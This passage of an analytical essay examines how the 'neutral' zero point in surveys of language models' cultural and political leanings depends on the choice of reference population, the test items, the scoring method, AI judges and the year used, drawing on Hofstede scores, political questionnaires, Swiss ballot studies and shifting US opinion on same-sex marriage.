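Since a low number means high importance, a group scores as more individualist when it values free time and interesting work more than security and the respect of its family. *C* is a constant that researchers can use to adjust the range in which the scores fall, according to *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives* (2023), which applies the module to language models and sets *C* to 0.

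The constant is harmless for Hofstede's purpose because *C* cancels out when researchers subtract one group's score from another's. However, it determines which side of 50 a group falls on. If a group rates all four things as equally important, both brackets are zero and its score is *C*. That puts the group at the collectivist end of a 0–100 scale if *C* is 0, but makes it appear perfectly balanced if *C* is 50.

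For example, in the undergraduate thesis *Dimensions of national culture*, Barbača Čuljak (2023) gave the module to 30 Croatians, 30 Germans and 30 Dutch people, mostly in their early twenties. The unadjusted individualism scores were 41 for Croatia, 55 for Germany and 83 for the Netherlands. Barbača Čuljak then added 12 points to each score to make them comparable with Hofstede's figures, which brought Germany up to its published score of 67. The anchor could instead have been either of the other two countries, since both also have published scores (80 for the Netherlands and 33 for Croatia).

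| Anchor country | Constant | Croatia | Germany | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 41 | 55 | 83 |
| Germany (used in the thesis) | +12 | 53 | 67 | 95 |
| Netherlands | −3 | 38 | 52 | 80 |
| Croatia | −8 | 33 | 47 | 75 |

Croatia is 14 points below Germany and 42 below the Netherlands in every row, but it is on the individualist side of 50 in one row and on the collectivist side in three. Germany also changes sides. The thesis interprets Croatia's 53 as a balance between personal and societal values, although the same 30 people would have scored as collectivists if the Dutch had been the anchor. A sample of 30 is far too small to characterise Croatians, but researchers would still have to choose an anchor even if they sampled 30,000.

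### Language models as survey respondents

In the 2024 study *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs*, a small Llama 2 chat model from Meta took this questionnaire and scored 20 on individualism in English and 94 in Chinese. On a shuffled version of the English test, its score fell to 8. A larger model of the same family scored 45 in English. These models are old, but the arithmetic applies to any model that takes the test.

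The 74-point gap between English and Chinese stays the same whatever the constant, so it is a real difference between the two sets of answers. It is smaller than it looks, though, because each step on the five-point answer scale counts for 35 points, and 74 points is therefore about two steps spread over four questions. The choice of constant determines which language looks neutral. If the constant were 30 points higher, the model would score 50 in English and 124 in Chinese. If it were 44 points lower, the model would score 50 in Chinese and −24 in English.

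Under this formula, a single respondent who answers in whole numbers can only score a multiple of 35 plus the constant *C*. With *C* at 0, the possible scores nearest the middle are 35 and 70, so no individual can score 50. Averaging over a national sample fills in the gaps. Averaging over many runs of a language model does too, but those runs all come from one system rather than from many different people.

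A matched sample is hard to define for a chatbot, which has no age, occupation, nationality or experience of working for a boss. A more defensible approach is to report only the differences between comparable cases, such as two models given the same prompts or one model prompted in two languages. The comparison between English and Chinese qualifies if the translations are equivalent.

Comparing a model's score with a country's published score is riskier. Gerlach and Eriksson gave three scales from the 2013 module to 22,863 people in 57 countries. Cronbach's alpha, which measures whether answers to a set of questions rise and fall together, was 0.04 for the four individualism questions. Researchers usually want at least 0.70. The countries' scores correlated only weakly with those that Hofstede's organisation publishes (0.23, where 1 would be perfect agreement). The question about personal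 time correlated slightly in the wrong direction.

Most of Gerlach and Eriksson's respondents were students, which might have distorted the results. But the same samples reproduced national differences in another set of values, autonomy values from the World Values Survey, with a correlation of 0.65, so Gerlach and Eriksson blame the questionnaire. A researcher who finds that a chatbot's score matches, for example, France's published score is comparing two sets of numbers that hardly agree even when people answer the questionnaire.

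The World Values Survey provides a broader reference population because it polls adults in more than 100 societies. Researchers can compare a model's answers with those of real respondents in each country without defining a neutral point. If they then mark the centre of the resulting map, it is the average of whichever countries took part.

Political tests given in many languages raise a similar problem. Nadeem and colleagues measured their DeepSeek model's Portuguese and Zulu answers from the same zero point. Speakers of the two languages mostly live under different party systems, so using one zero point for both means assuming that they share a political centre.

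### The centre of whose politics

The political centre differs between countries. In Britain, both the Conservatives and Labour support the National Health Service, a tax-funded system that treats everyone. In the United States, a comparable system is supported mainly by one wing of the Democratic Party. A chatbot that endorses such a system would be in the mainstream in Britain but well to the left in the United States. If it also defends a citizen's right to own a handgun, most Republicans would agree, but almost no British politicians would.

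The centre also depends on whether researchers count voters or legislators. Suppose a parliament has two parties, and researchers place its members on a scale from −10 (left) to +10 (right). The left party's members average −6 and hold 55% of the seats, and the right party's average +8 and hold 45%. The point halfway between the parties is +1. The mean of all members is +0.3, because the left party has more of them. If the parties don't overlap, the median member belongs to the left party and sits well to the left of zero. The median voter may be at −1, since voters combine left-wing and right-wing opinions more freely than politicians do. A chatbot at 0 would then be to the left of the halfway point and to the right of the median voter.

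The halfway point between two groups of legislators is the zero in one part of Rozado's *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025), a study published by the Manhattan Institute, an American think tank. Besides the questionnaires mentioned earlier, Rozado analysed the remarks of members of Congress from 2010 to 2022. He picked out 1,000 two-word terms that Democrats used disproportionately, such as "gun violence" and "minimum wage", and 1,000 that Republicans did, such as "southern border" and "tax increases". He then had language models write policy recommendations and comments on public figures, and measured how far their use of these terms diverged from each party's:

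score = divergence from Democrats − divergence from Republicans

The divergence is zero when two bodies of text use the terms in the same proportions, and it grows as the proportions become less alike. A negative score means a model writes more like the Democrats. A score of zero means its vocabulary is equally far from what Democrats and Republicans said in Congress in those years. The vocabulary doesn't have to be close to either party's, so a manifesto from a country with very different parties might also score zero.

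All the conversational models came out on the Democratic side. The base models did too, but by much less.

Rozado questions what this zero represents outside Congress. Terms that Democrats favour, such as "health insurance", may be more common in everyday language than Republican ones such as "fiscal year" or "marine corps". He offers this as a speculative explanation for why RightwingGPT, an experimental model trained on right-leaning text, used Republican terms only slightly more than Democratic ones. If it is correct, the conversations of a politically balanced group of Americans would score as Democratic, and so would a chatbot that talked like them.

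To validate the method, Rozado applied it to a million articles from 48 news outlets and compared the results with ratings of the outlets' bias by the company AllSides. The correlation was 0.80, which is good evidence that the method puts outlets in roughly the right order. But it is no evidence that the zero is in the right place, because adding the same number to every score leaves a correlation unchanged. Testing the zero would require checking where the outlets that AllSides rates as "center" fall on the scale.

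The other three methods in the study each have their own zero. One relies on a language model to judge which policy recommendations count as centrist in the United States. Another compares how positively the models write about left-wing and right-wing public figures, most of whom Rozado sorted by their labels on Wikipedia. The third uses questionnaires, whose publishers set the zero. To combine the four results in one ranking, Rozado converted them to *z*-scores, so zero became the average of the systems compared. If he had added ten right-leaning models, the combined scores of all the others would have shifted to the left, even though what they wrote stayed the same.

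Rozado's results still show a lean to the left. Three of his four methods put both conversational and base models left of their respective zeros, and the questionnaires do the same for the conversational ones. His finding that conversational models use more Democratic language than base models does not depend on where the zero is set. He notes that he worked from a mostly American standpoint and that the results may not apply elsewhere. The study supports the claim that popular chatbots were left of the middle of American politics, as defined by Congress and the other yardsticks he used. Calling them left of neutral requires the further assumption that this middle is neutral.

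### Candidates for a global system

For an AI system with users all over the world, neither the US Congress nor the staff of IBM is an obvious reference population. A developer might instead count every person in the world equally, count every country equally, count the system's users, or count the people who wrote its training data. The table applies these four options to a world of only four countries, using Hofstede's original individualism scores. The percentages are each country's weight. Those in the second row come from rounded current populations (340 million, 1.45 billion, 280 million and 18 million), and those in the last two rows are invented.

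| Reference population | United States (91) | India (48) | Indonesia (14) | Guatemala (6) | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every country equally | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 39.8 |
| Every person equally | 16.3% | 69.4% | 13.4% | 0.9% | 50.1 |
| Users | 40% | 40% | 18% | 2% | 58.2 |
| Authors of training data | 85% | 10% | 4% | 1% | 82.8 |

A chatbot that scores 55 is individualist by the first two standards and collectivist by the last two. To move it to the middle, a developer would have to make it more collectivist under either of the first two standards and more individualist under either of the last two.

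International surveys often count countries equally by default. Their samples tend to be of similar size whatever the country's population, according to a guide from ReStore, a British archive of material on research methods. Unless researchers apply a population weight, small countries contribute as much as large ones. If Guatemala and India count equally, one Guatemalan carries about 80 times the weight of one Indian.

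Counting every person equally avoids this, but it requires data from everywhere. The Culture Factor has scores for about 100 countries and says that no data exist for some others. An average of "the world" therefore leaves out people whom no survey has reached, and researchers have to guess how they would have answered.

A company knows better than any survey organisation how many users it has and where they live. But the average user changes whenever the company enters a new market or raises its price. A model could be in the middle in January and off-centre by June because many people in Indonesia had signed up. The company must also decide whether to count accounts or conversations, and counting conversations gives more weight to people who use the system all day.

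The people who wrote the training data are harder to identify. Rozado notes that the leading developers of closed models do not disclose what is in their training data, and he considers it an open question where the mild lean in base models comes from. A base model learns to imitate its training data, so if those data are the reference population, a model that imitated them perfectly would score zero by definition, whatever opinions they contained. That score would not show whether the internet over-represents some groups.

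### Whether a world average is impartial

A defender of the midpoint may reply that, of these candidates, the world average deserves special status because it counts every person once. No country, party or company would set the midpoint, and each person would have the same influence on it, as in the principle of one person, one vote. This is a strong reason to prefer a world average to the vocabulary of American legislators, and a developer who adopted that average could explain the choice to users in any country.

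Even if everyone is counted once, the middle depends on which average is used. Suppose the world has five people, with individualism scores of 10, 20, 30, 90 and 100. The mean is 50 and the median is 30. Both treat the five people alike, since swapping any two people's scores would change neither figure. Yet a chatbot scoring 40 would be too collectivist relative to the mean and too individualist relative to the median.

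Giving everyone equal influence also leaves some people much further from the average than others. In the four-country example, the world average of 50.1 is about 2 points from India's score and 44 from Guatemala's, largely because India has many more people. When a Guatemalan asks whether to move abroad while her mother is ill, a chatbot set to the world average will give far more individualist advice than her neighbours would. An Indian user with the same question would hardly notice a difference.

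The defender can correctly point out that any single setting will be further from some people than from others. In an election, the outvoted minority has to accept the result because the country can only have one government. But a chatbot can respond differently to different users, so the Guatemalan may reasonably ask why the advice she gets should follow a worldwide count. The developer could answer that every person deserves equal weight. That is a respectable moral principle, but people who would rather give equal weight to nations, or let each society set its own middle, reject it.

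## How the choice of questions and scoring moves the zero

Even if everyone accepted the same reference population, the zero would still depend on the questions. A respondent compared with the same people on two tests can fall on opposite sides of the midpoint because the statements in one test are easier to accept than those in the other. Premise 1 therefore also has to hold when a researcher replaces one set of questions with another.

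### Easy and hard statements

Exam scores have the same problem. A student who scores 90% on single-digit addition may be weaker at arithmetic than one who scores 50% on multiplying three-digit numbers. Item response theory deals with this by placing students' ability and the problems' difficulty on the same scale. *FoundationalASSIST* (2026), an educational dataset for work with language models, defines a problem's difficulty as the ability at which a student has a 50% chance of solving it. On a political test, agreeing with an item takes the place of solving a problem, and the item's difficulty is called its location.

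For a right-coded statement, meaning one where agreement points to the right, the usual formula is:

P(agree) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*t* − *b*)))

Here *t* is the respondent's position, *b* is the item's location and *a* is the item's sharpness, with positive positions on the right. The probability of agreeing is 50% when *t* equals *b*, and it rises as *t* increases. When *a* is large, the probability climbs steeply around *b*, but when *a* is close to 0, everyone agrees about half of the time.

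In this example, *a* is 1 and the respondent is exactly in the middle of the reference population, at *t* = 0. A mild right-coded statement, such as "Small firms should pay less tax", might have a location of −1, which means that someone clearly left of centre, at *t* = −1, is as likely to agree as not. The respondent in the middle agrees with a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or 73%. A strong statement, such as "The state should abolish income tax", might have a location of +1, and the same respondent agrees with a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(1)), or 27%.

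If each agreement counts as +1 and each disagreement as −1, the respondent averages 0.73 − 0.27 = +0.46 on a test of mild items, well to the right of the midpoint. On a test of strong items, the same respondent averages −0.46.

The Political Compass mixes items of both kinds. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) reprints its propositions. One is that good parents sometimes have to spank their children, which plenty of people accept. Another is that people with serious inheritable disabilities "should not be allowed to reproduce", which few mainstream conservatives would endorse. If rejecting that proposition counts towards the libertarian pole, it moves nearly every conservative's score in that direction.

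The publisher does not disclose how much each answer counts, so *Navigating the digital spectrum* reconstructs the scoring rule. The reconstruction has a typical error of about 0.003 on a scale from −10 to +10, so others can now compute scores accurately without knowing why the publisher chose those weights.

### What balancing cures

Test designers often try to include as many left-coded statements as right-coded ones. This corrects for habitual agreement, which *Framing the Narrative* (2026) lists as a known risk of agree/disagree formats for language models. The Political Compass lacks this balance. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) codes 36 of its items as right-wing, 20 as left-wing and 6 as non-political. If every item had equal weight, a model that agreed with everything would score 16/62, or +0.26, on a scale from −1 (left) to +1 (right).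 With 28 items on each side, the same model would score zero.

The error can be large. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) gave personality questionnaires to 56 models and compared their answers to items worded in opposite directions, such as 33 items where agreement indicates neuroticism and 27 where it indicates the reverse. This comparison separates a trait from a habit of answering a certain way regardless of what the item says, and it showed that the models' apparent profiles were largely a measurement artifact. Using equal numbers of items in each direction removes the habit from the average score.

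However, having equal numbers of left-coded and right-coded items does not guarantee that their locations are equal. Agreement with a left-coded item becomes less likely as *t* rises, so the formula for these items has no minus sign in front of *a*. A mild left-coded item then has a location of +1 and a strong one has a location of −1. The respondent in the middle again agrees with 73% of the mild items and 27% of the strong ones. Each test below has ten right-coded and ten left-coded items.

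| Right-coded items | Left-coded items | Average score at *t* = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | Mild | 0 |
| Strong | Strong | 0 |
| Strong | Mild | −0.46 |
| Mild | Strong | +0.46 |

A test that pairs "the state should abolish income tax" with "hospitals should treat the poor" has one item for each side, but it puts the middle respondent on the left. Unequal sharpness also shifts this respondent's score. If all items are mild, but the right-coded ones have an *a* of 2 and the left-coded ones an *a* of 0.5, the middle respondent scores +0.26.

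Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, balance their items more thoroughly than most. For each side, they take the share of answers that agree with its statements and subtract the share that disagree. The overall score is half the difference between the two results:

bias = (result for right-coded statements − result for left-coded statements) / 2

The number of items on each side then no longer matters, and a model that agrees with everything scores (1 − 1) / 2 = 0. The team also had GPT-4 write a politically reversed version of every statement.

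Reversing statements removes the effect of yes-saying but doesn't change their location, because someone who is equally likely to accept or reject a statement is also equally likely to accept or reject its denial. The respondent in the middle agrees with 27% of strong right-coded statements and with 73% of their denials, and both results score −0.46. In one of the team's examples, the original statement praises a strong leader who need not bother with parliament and elections, and the reversed one calls for a leader who is accountable to both. If agreeing with the first counts as right-wing and agreeing with the second as left-wing, a conservative who believes in parliamentary democracy scores as left-wing on both.

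Item response theory itself offers a better defence of premise 1. If researchers know *a* and *b* for every item, they can solve the formula for the respondent's position:

*t* = *b* + ln(P / (1 − P)) / *a*

For the mild items this gives −1 + 1 = 0, and for the strong items +1 − 1 = 0. The two tests, whose results differed by 0.92 points, now give the same result, and in principle any other set of calibrated items would too. A defender can therefore say that raw averages depend on the items but properly estimated positions do not.

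This is correct but incomplete, because the item locations have to be estimated from somebody's answers. Adding 3 to every *t* and every *b* leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the answers alone can't determine where zero lies. Researchers usually set zero at the average of the people they calibrated the items on, so it still depends on the reference population.

The method also assumes that an item works the same way for everyone. A statement might divide American voters sharply but trigger a stock reply from a chatbot. Wachter and colleagues estimated their items from language models instead of using human calibrations, with 105 replies per model to each statement. But they used only six models, four of which they had trained to be partisan, so the average would depend on how far that training had pushed those four.

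### Questionnaires and ballots in Switzerland

Swiss citizens vote on federal proposals about four times a year, so researchers can compare what a model endorses on a questionnaire with how it votes on actual proposals. Barmettler (2026) gave language models both tasks in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*.

The questionnaire was Smartvote, a voting advice tool whose 2023 edition has 75 policy questions, such as whether Switzerland should introduce a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month. Barmettler asked 72 models these questions in German and kept the 66 that answered enough of them. He dropped eight questions about dividing up a budget because they did not fit the analysis, which left 67. The study compared the models' answers with those of 184 elected members of the National Council, the larger chamber of parliament, from its six main parties. All 66 models fell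 in a narrow cluster to the left of the parliamentary average.

Barmettler then measured how closely each model agreed with each party and correlated this with the party's place from left to right. The correlation can range from −1, where agreement falls with every step to the right, to +1, where it rises. For the eight models that also completed the second task, the mean correlation was −0.77.

In that second task, nine leading models voted Yes or No on 48 federal proposals from March 2021 to March 2026. In the main condition, they read the short German summary from the official booklet that voters receive. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of these requests, which left eight models. Barmettler compared their votes with the parties' official recommendations, and the mean correlation was +0.34.

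A correlation summarizes a peak in the middle poorly, and none of the eight correlations was individually significant. The party figures are clearer. Five of the eight models agreed most with Die Mitte ("The Centre"). Agreement with the Social Democrats was 37 percentage points lower on the ballots than on the Smartvote questionnaire, while agreement with the FDP, a centre-right party, was only 6 points lower. The models were 4 points closer to the Social Democrats than to Die Mitte on Smartvote, but 22 points closer to Die Mitte on the ballots.

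Barmettler's main explanation is that Smartvote asks about principles, whereas a ballot presents a particular bill with its costs. This might matter because principles and bills can have different item locations. With a sharpness of 1, a respondent slightly left of centre, at *t* = −0.5, has an 82% probability of accepting a mild left-coded principle located at +1, but only a 27% probability of accepting a demanding left-wing bill located at −1.5. Such a respondent would look left-wing on Smartvote and centrist at the ballot box without being inconsistent. Barmettler did not estimate item locations, so this remains a possible reading of the results.

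Two of the models mostly voted No. Of the 48 proposals, Grok 4.20 approved 3 and Mistral Large approved 8. Yes was the progressive answer on 23 proposals and the conservative answer on 17. Grok voted No on 91% of the progressive proposals and 94% of the conservative ones, and Mistral voted No on 78% and 88%. Neither difference was significant. Barmettler attributes the pattern to an aversion to change, which may be a stance of its own, but a left-right scale does not measure it.

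The mix of proposals on the ballot then determines such a model's score. If a progressive answer counts as −1 and a conservative one as +1, Grok averages +0.10 over these 40 votes, close to the midpoint. If 35 of the proposals had been progressive and 5 conservative, a model that rejected everything would score +0.75 and look firmly right-wing. With the numbers reversed, it would score −0.75.

The mix of subjects also matters. On Smartvote, the models were significantly left of the legislators in 9 of 13 policy areas, but not in security, foreign policy, ethics, or democracy and media. A questionnaire drawn only from those four areas might have shown no lean.

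The study has several weaknesses. The comparison between the two tasks rests on eight models, and its p-value of 0.008 is the smallest that the test can produce with eight pairs. That value does mean that the correlation rose in every model, but eight is too few to show whether a model's place on Smartvote predicts its votes. (The correlation between the two was −0.25, with a p-value of 0.55.)

The answer format also changed from four options to two. Barmettler argues that this can lower overall agreement but can't reverse the trend, and accepts that the two effects can't be fully separated.

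The models may also have memorised the results. GPT-5.4 voted with the majority of the Swiss public in 97.9% of cases. For the models with known release dates, Barmettler compared votes held before and after release and found no significant drop, although two of the models had only eight later votes each. Barmettler adds that having memorised an outcome does not determine which party a model's vote matches. But if the public usually sides with the centre parties, a model that recalled the results would agree most with those parties.

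The language of the proposals also affected the answers. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four national languages on 97.9% of votes, and Mistral did so on 50%. Mistral's share of Yes votes rose from 17% in German to 82% in Romansh, partly because it refused 42% of the Romansh requests.

### One model on several tests

Researchers have questioned the use of political questionnaires on language models since at least 2024, when Röttger and colleagues published "Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?". They found that models gave substantively different answers when forced to pick one of the Political Compass test's four options than when they could reply freely, and that small changes in the wording of the request changed the scores. The models they tested are now old, but later studies have examined both points.

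Faulborn and colleagues asked whether better questions would change the results. They object that the publisher of the Political Compass has documented little about how it developed or tested the items. They also consider some items loaded or irrelevant, such as one about astrology. They instead took political items from the World Values Survey and a related European study. Eleven models answered 89 statements from both sources, each in 30 variants with three runs per variant, for a total of 88,110 replies. A classifier then sorted the replies into agreement, disagreement, neutral and unrelated.

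Models trained as assistants leaned left on both sets of questions, and none of the eleven was clearly on the right. But the Political Compass made some models, especially GPT-3.5, look more left-wing than the survey items did. The team compared the model rankings from the two sets using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if every pair of models is in the same order and −1 if every pair is reversed. It was 0.71 for economic questions and 0.60 for cultural ones. Eleven models make 55 pairs, so, ignoring ties, about 8 pairs changed order on the economic questions and 11 on the cultural ones.

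One example in the paper shows how the choice of items affects the result. GPT-3.5 agreed with the Political Compass statement that people who refuse to work should not expect society's support. It also agreed with the World Values Survey statement that government should do more to provide for everyone. Faulborn and colleagues present these as opposite responses caused by the statements' framing. But many people hold both views, and a respondent near the middle should accept a mild statement from either side, yet a test with only one of the two statements would record a lean.

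The study tested old models, and it kept only about two thirds of the replies because its classifier was not confident enough about the rest. Sound survey design also does not establish that the zero is neutral. The World Values Survey's documentation gives good reason to think that its items measure political attitudes, but it does not show that a person who accepts half of them takes no side.

Sakhawat and colleagues tested 26 more recent models on three questionnaires, the Political Compass, SapplyValues and 8Values, ten times each. Economic scores correlated strongly across the three (0.91 to 0.92). The Political Compass's social axis, which runs from libertarian to authoritarian, barely correlated with the authority axis of SapplyValues (0.03). It correlated much more strongly with the SapplyValues axis for cultural progressivism (0.72).

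The zero therefore falls in very different places on two axes that are both meant to measure authority. Based on the averages in the paper's appendix, 25 of the 26 models are on the libertarian side of the Political Compass, while 21 of the same 26 are on the authoritarian side of SapplyValues. Gemini 2.5 Pro scores −7.79 on the Political Compass, the most libertarian result of any model, and +1.30 on SapplyValues.

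Two tests can correlate strongly and still have their zeros in different places. On the economic axes, Grok 4 scores −0.44 on the Political Compass, slightly left of zero, and +1.50 on SapplyValues, to the right. On 8Values, where 50 is the middle and higher numbers mean more economic equality, it scores 47.8, also slightly to the right. Chance could explain why the Political Compass and 8Values scores are off the middle, since repeated runs varied by 0.39 and 3.2 points respectively. The SapplyValues score is nearly three standard deviations from zero.

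Sakhawat and colleagues also retested the effect of wording by giving seven models ten versions of the introductory line, derived from Röttger and colleagues. On most axes, differences between models explained over 90% of the variation in scores, and the wording explained less than 2%. This is good evidence that the scores are not just noise, but it has little bearing on the other finding from 2024, because the models still had to pick from a fixed list of answers rather than reply freely.

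### AI judges as a source of the zero

An AI judge's ratings of free text depend on where the judge places the middle of the scale. In the audit by Sakhawat and colleagues, the 26 models rated 1,063 news articles from −3 (far left) to +3 (far right). Their ratings were on average 0.26 points to the left of the labels from Ground News, which combines assessments from three organisations that monitor media bias. The paper describes this as a tendency to classify neutral content as slightly left-leaning.

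The evidence for that description is weaker than it looks, because the 0.26 is an average over all articles, including those from partisan outlets. Each article also takes its outlet's label, so a weather report from a right-wing newspaper counts as right-wing, and a judge that correctly rates it neutral appears to err to the left. By the paper's counts, the labels in the sample average about +0.09. A judge that rated every article 0 would therefore appear to lean left by 0.09 points, about a third of the reported shift.

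The differences between the judges are harder to dismiss, because all of them rated essentially the same articles. The average shift ranged from −1.06 for Microsoft's small Phi-3.5 model to +0.09 for GPT-5 Nano. Replacing one with the other would move the zero by more than a full category. The judges' own scores on the political questionnaires did not significantly predict their errors, so choosing a judge that scores near the centre would not solve the problem.

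Using several judges does not necessarily help either. Khetan and Khetan's three judges placed the balanced text at +15.5 and hardly differed from one another (the standard deviation was 1.59). The researchers rightly take this as a sign of consistency, but judges who all scored too high by a similar amount would also be consistent.

A judge's zero can also depend on its instructions, which often include a few worked examples of how to rate. In an experiment on questions about videos, *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) found that examples skewed towards acceptance raised the judge's acceptance rate 20 to 30 points above the human consensus, while an equal skew towards rejection left it near the consensus. Political ratings may not behave the same way, but if they do, left-wing and right-wing examples might not shift the judge's zero by equal amounts.

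Researchers could correct a judge by having it rate texts that people have already rated, then subtracting the average difference from its scores. This is sensible, but it sets the judge's zero to the human raters' zero, which depends on their politics.

### Whether rankings are enough

A defender of these tests may accept this and reply that the tests don't need an exact zero, because buyers and regulators mostly want to know how models compare. If one test puts every model 2 points further left than another test does, the order of the models stays the same.

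The evidence partly supports this. The economic rankings in the audit by Sakhawat and colleagues hardly depend on the questionnaire. *Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of how models treat countries in international conflicts, had a second AI judge from a different developer rescore all the answers and found consistent rankings. A claim such as "model A is to the left of model B on economic questions" can therefore be well founded even if nobody knows where the middle is.

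However, rankings carry over only between tests that measure the same thing, and two tests of "authority" may not. The size of the gaps between models is less stable than their order. For example, with a sharpness of 1, respondents at *t* = 0 and *t* = 1 differ by 15 percentage points in how often they accept mild right-coded items and by 23 points on strong ones.

Claims about neutrality also need a different kind of ranking. "Closest to neutral" orders models by their distance from zero, as Trakkr's list does, and that order changes when the zero moves. Consider three models on one scale:

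| Position of the zero | Model A | Model B | Model C | Closest to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −3 | −1 | +2 | B |
| 3 points further left | 0 | +2 | +5 | A |
| 2 points further right | −5 | −3 | 0 | C |

Model A is the furthest left and model C the furthest right in every row, but each of the three models scores closest to zero in one row. A developer whose model moves from −3 to −1 between two releases can truthfully report that it now answers further to the right on the same test. If the zero should be at −3, however, the model has moved away from the middle.

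## How the middle moves with the Overton window

After choosing a reference population and a set of questions, a developer must still choose which year's answers set the zero. If Premise 1 were true, the year wouldn't matter, because a fixed point of the dimension would be in the same place in 2004 and in 2026. But on some subjects, American opinion changed so much between those years that an unchanged view ended up on the other side of the middle.

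### What the Overton window is

The window is named after Joseph Overton of the Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank in Michigan, who developed the idea in the mid-1990s. According to the center, politicians generally pursue only policies that people throughout society accept as legitimate. These policies are inside the window, and a politician who champions one outside it risks losing support. In education, for example, tax-funded districts, charter schools and regulated private schools are all inside the window. Hardly any politician proposes ending all government involvement in education or sending every child to a federally controlled school, so both ideas are outside it.

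Lehman (2009), then the Center's president, recalls that Overton arranged policies vertically, from less free at the bottom to more free at the top, to avoid a left-right comparison. The window covers a group of neighbouring policies on this line. It can move up or down, and widen or narrow. In Lehman's account, politicians rarely move it, because political change generally follows social change.

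The centre of the window can differ from both the median voter's view and the halfway point between the parties. Suppose the median voter's first choice is 4 on a scale from 0 to 10, the two parties average 3 and 8, and voters will tolerate anything from 2 to 8. The halfway point between the parties is then 5.5, and the centre of the window is 5. If a campaign makes policies up to 10 tolerable without making them anyone's first choice, the centre of the window moves to 6, but the median and the halfway point don't change.

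### Civil unions, 2004 to 2026

An American may have long thought that same-sex couples should be able to form civil unions, with some of the rights of married couples, but not marry. While this person's view stayed the same, support for same-sex marriage rose from 27% of US adults in 1996 to 71% in 2022 and 2023, then fell to 65% by May 2026, according to Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026).

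That question has only two answers, so it doesn't show where civil unions stood. Some pollsters offered a middle option. The table combines four such polls, from Gallup, CBS News (quoted by Queerty, 2008), CBS News and *The New York Times* (reported by Talking Points Memo), and Ipsos' *LGBT+ Pride Report 2026* (2026). For the mean, no recognition counts as −1, civil unions as 0 and marriage as +1. The mean and median leave out people who gave none of these answers.

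| Poll | No recognition | Civil unions or similar | Marriage | Mean | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, November 2004 | 43% | 32% | 21% | −0.23 | Civil unions |
| CBS News, June 2008 | 36% | 28% | 30% | −0.06 | Civil unions |
| CBS News/New York Times, 2012 | 33% | 24% | 38% | +0.05 | Civil unions |
| Ipsos, April–May 2026 | 18% | 11% | 56% | +0.45 | Marriage |

The supporter of civil unions is at 0 in every row. In 2004, that position was more permissive than the average American's. By 2026 it was much more restrictive than the average, and about two thirds of people with an opinion wanted more recognition than this person did.

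Calculating the means requires assuming that civil unions lie exactly halfway between the other two answers, which is disputable. The medians require only that the three answers be in the right order. Civil unions were the median answer in the first three polls, although they were never the most popular one.

The polls are not perfectly comparable. Ipsos surveyed people under 75 online, asked about "some kind of legal recognition" instead of civil unions, and let respondents say they were not sure, which 16% of Americans did. Earlier questions in a survey could also change the result. Gallup found 33% support for same-sex marriage in early March 2004, 42% in May, when questions about the legality of gay relations came first, and 32% in July, when they did not. An effect of about ten points is too small to explain the rise in support for marriage from 21% to 56%, but it leaves uncertain exactly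 which year civil unions stopped being the middle.

The positions of presidential candidates also changed. CNN's *The country did a complete 180 on a once-divisive issue* recalls that in 2004 President Bush campaigned for a constitutional amendment against same-sex marriage, while his Democratic opponent, John Kerry, opposed such marriages in his own state. Supporting same-sex marriage was arguably outside the window for a presidential candidate, even though a quarter of voters in that year's exit polls supported it. Barack Obama still opposed it when he won in 2008, but he supported it when he won again in 2012.

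Since 2022, opinion has moved in the other direction, mostly among Republicans. In Gallup's polls, Republican support for same-sex marriage fell from 55% in 2022 to 37% in 2026, while Democratic support was 87% in both years. The halfway point between the parties therefore fell from 71% to 62%. Support among all adults fell less, from 71% to 65%. A survey by PRRI, an American research organisation that studies religion and public opinion, also found 65% support overall, but its halfway point between the parties was 66%, 4 points higher than Gallup's, because it found 49% support among Republicans and 83% among Democrats.

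### A compromise that lost its majority

"Don't ask, don't tell" was the US military's policy on gay and lesbian service members from the 1990s until its repeal. The military did not ask recruits whether they were gay, but it discharged those who revealed that they were. The policy lay between banning gay people from serving and letting them serve openly.

When Gallup asked Americans to choose among these three options in 2000, 41% chose open service, 38% the existing policy, and 17% a complete ban. In 2007, the figures were 46%, 36% and 15%. The median respondent chose the existing policy both times, but only narrowly in 2007. By May 2010, though, 70% favoured letting openly gay men and lesbians serve, and in 2019, 83% thought the armed forces should hire gay people.

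The policy was the median position partly because Gallup offered it as an option. In a 2004 question that allowed only support or opposition, 63% already favoured open service. Some of them would presumably have chosen the compromise if the question had included it.

The case shows that a large majority can come to reject a median position within a decade or two. A chatbot aligned with the median American in 2000 would have endorsed discharging soldiers for saying they were gay. It would have scored zero by the standards of 2000 but clearly off-centre by those of 2019.

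The case does not prove that the later majority is right. If popularity made a policy right, the compromise would have been right in 2000. People who think the policy was unjust need a moral argument, such as that it punished honesty or treated equally capable soldiers unequally, and they could have made that argument when the policy was popular. The case also does not show that compromises generally turn out worse than the positions at the poles, since a complete ban was rejected even more thoroughly. Prohibition, which the Mackinac Center uses as an example of a shift, was an uncompromising policy that has moved from inside the window to outside it. In a later interview reported by the Mackinac Center, Lehman says that changes in what people find acceptable are not always for the better.

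### Moving the middle on purpose

According to the Mackinac Center (2025), Overton developed the window to explain to potential donors how a think tank can influence policy without taking part in elections or voting on bills. A think tank can publish research, find persuasive messages and build coalitions until politicians can safely adopt an idea. The Center is open about using the concept this way to promote its own policies. Brown, writing on the University of Oxford's practical ethics blog, describes the aim as making previously unthinkable ideas part of the debate.

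One side can move the halfway point between two poles just by changing its own position. This can be much quicker than persuading the public, which takes years and may fail. With poles at −5 and +5, the halfway point is 0. If the positive side moves to +9, the halfway point becomes (−5 + 9) / 2, or +2, even though nobody else has moved.

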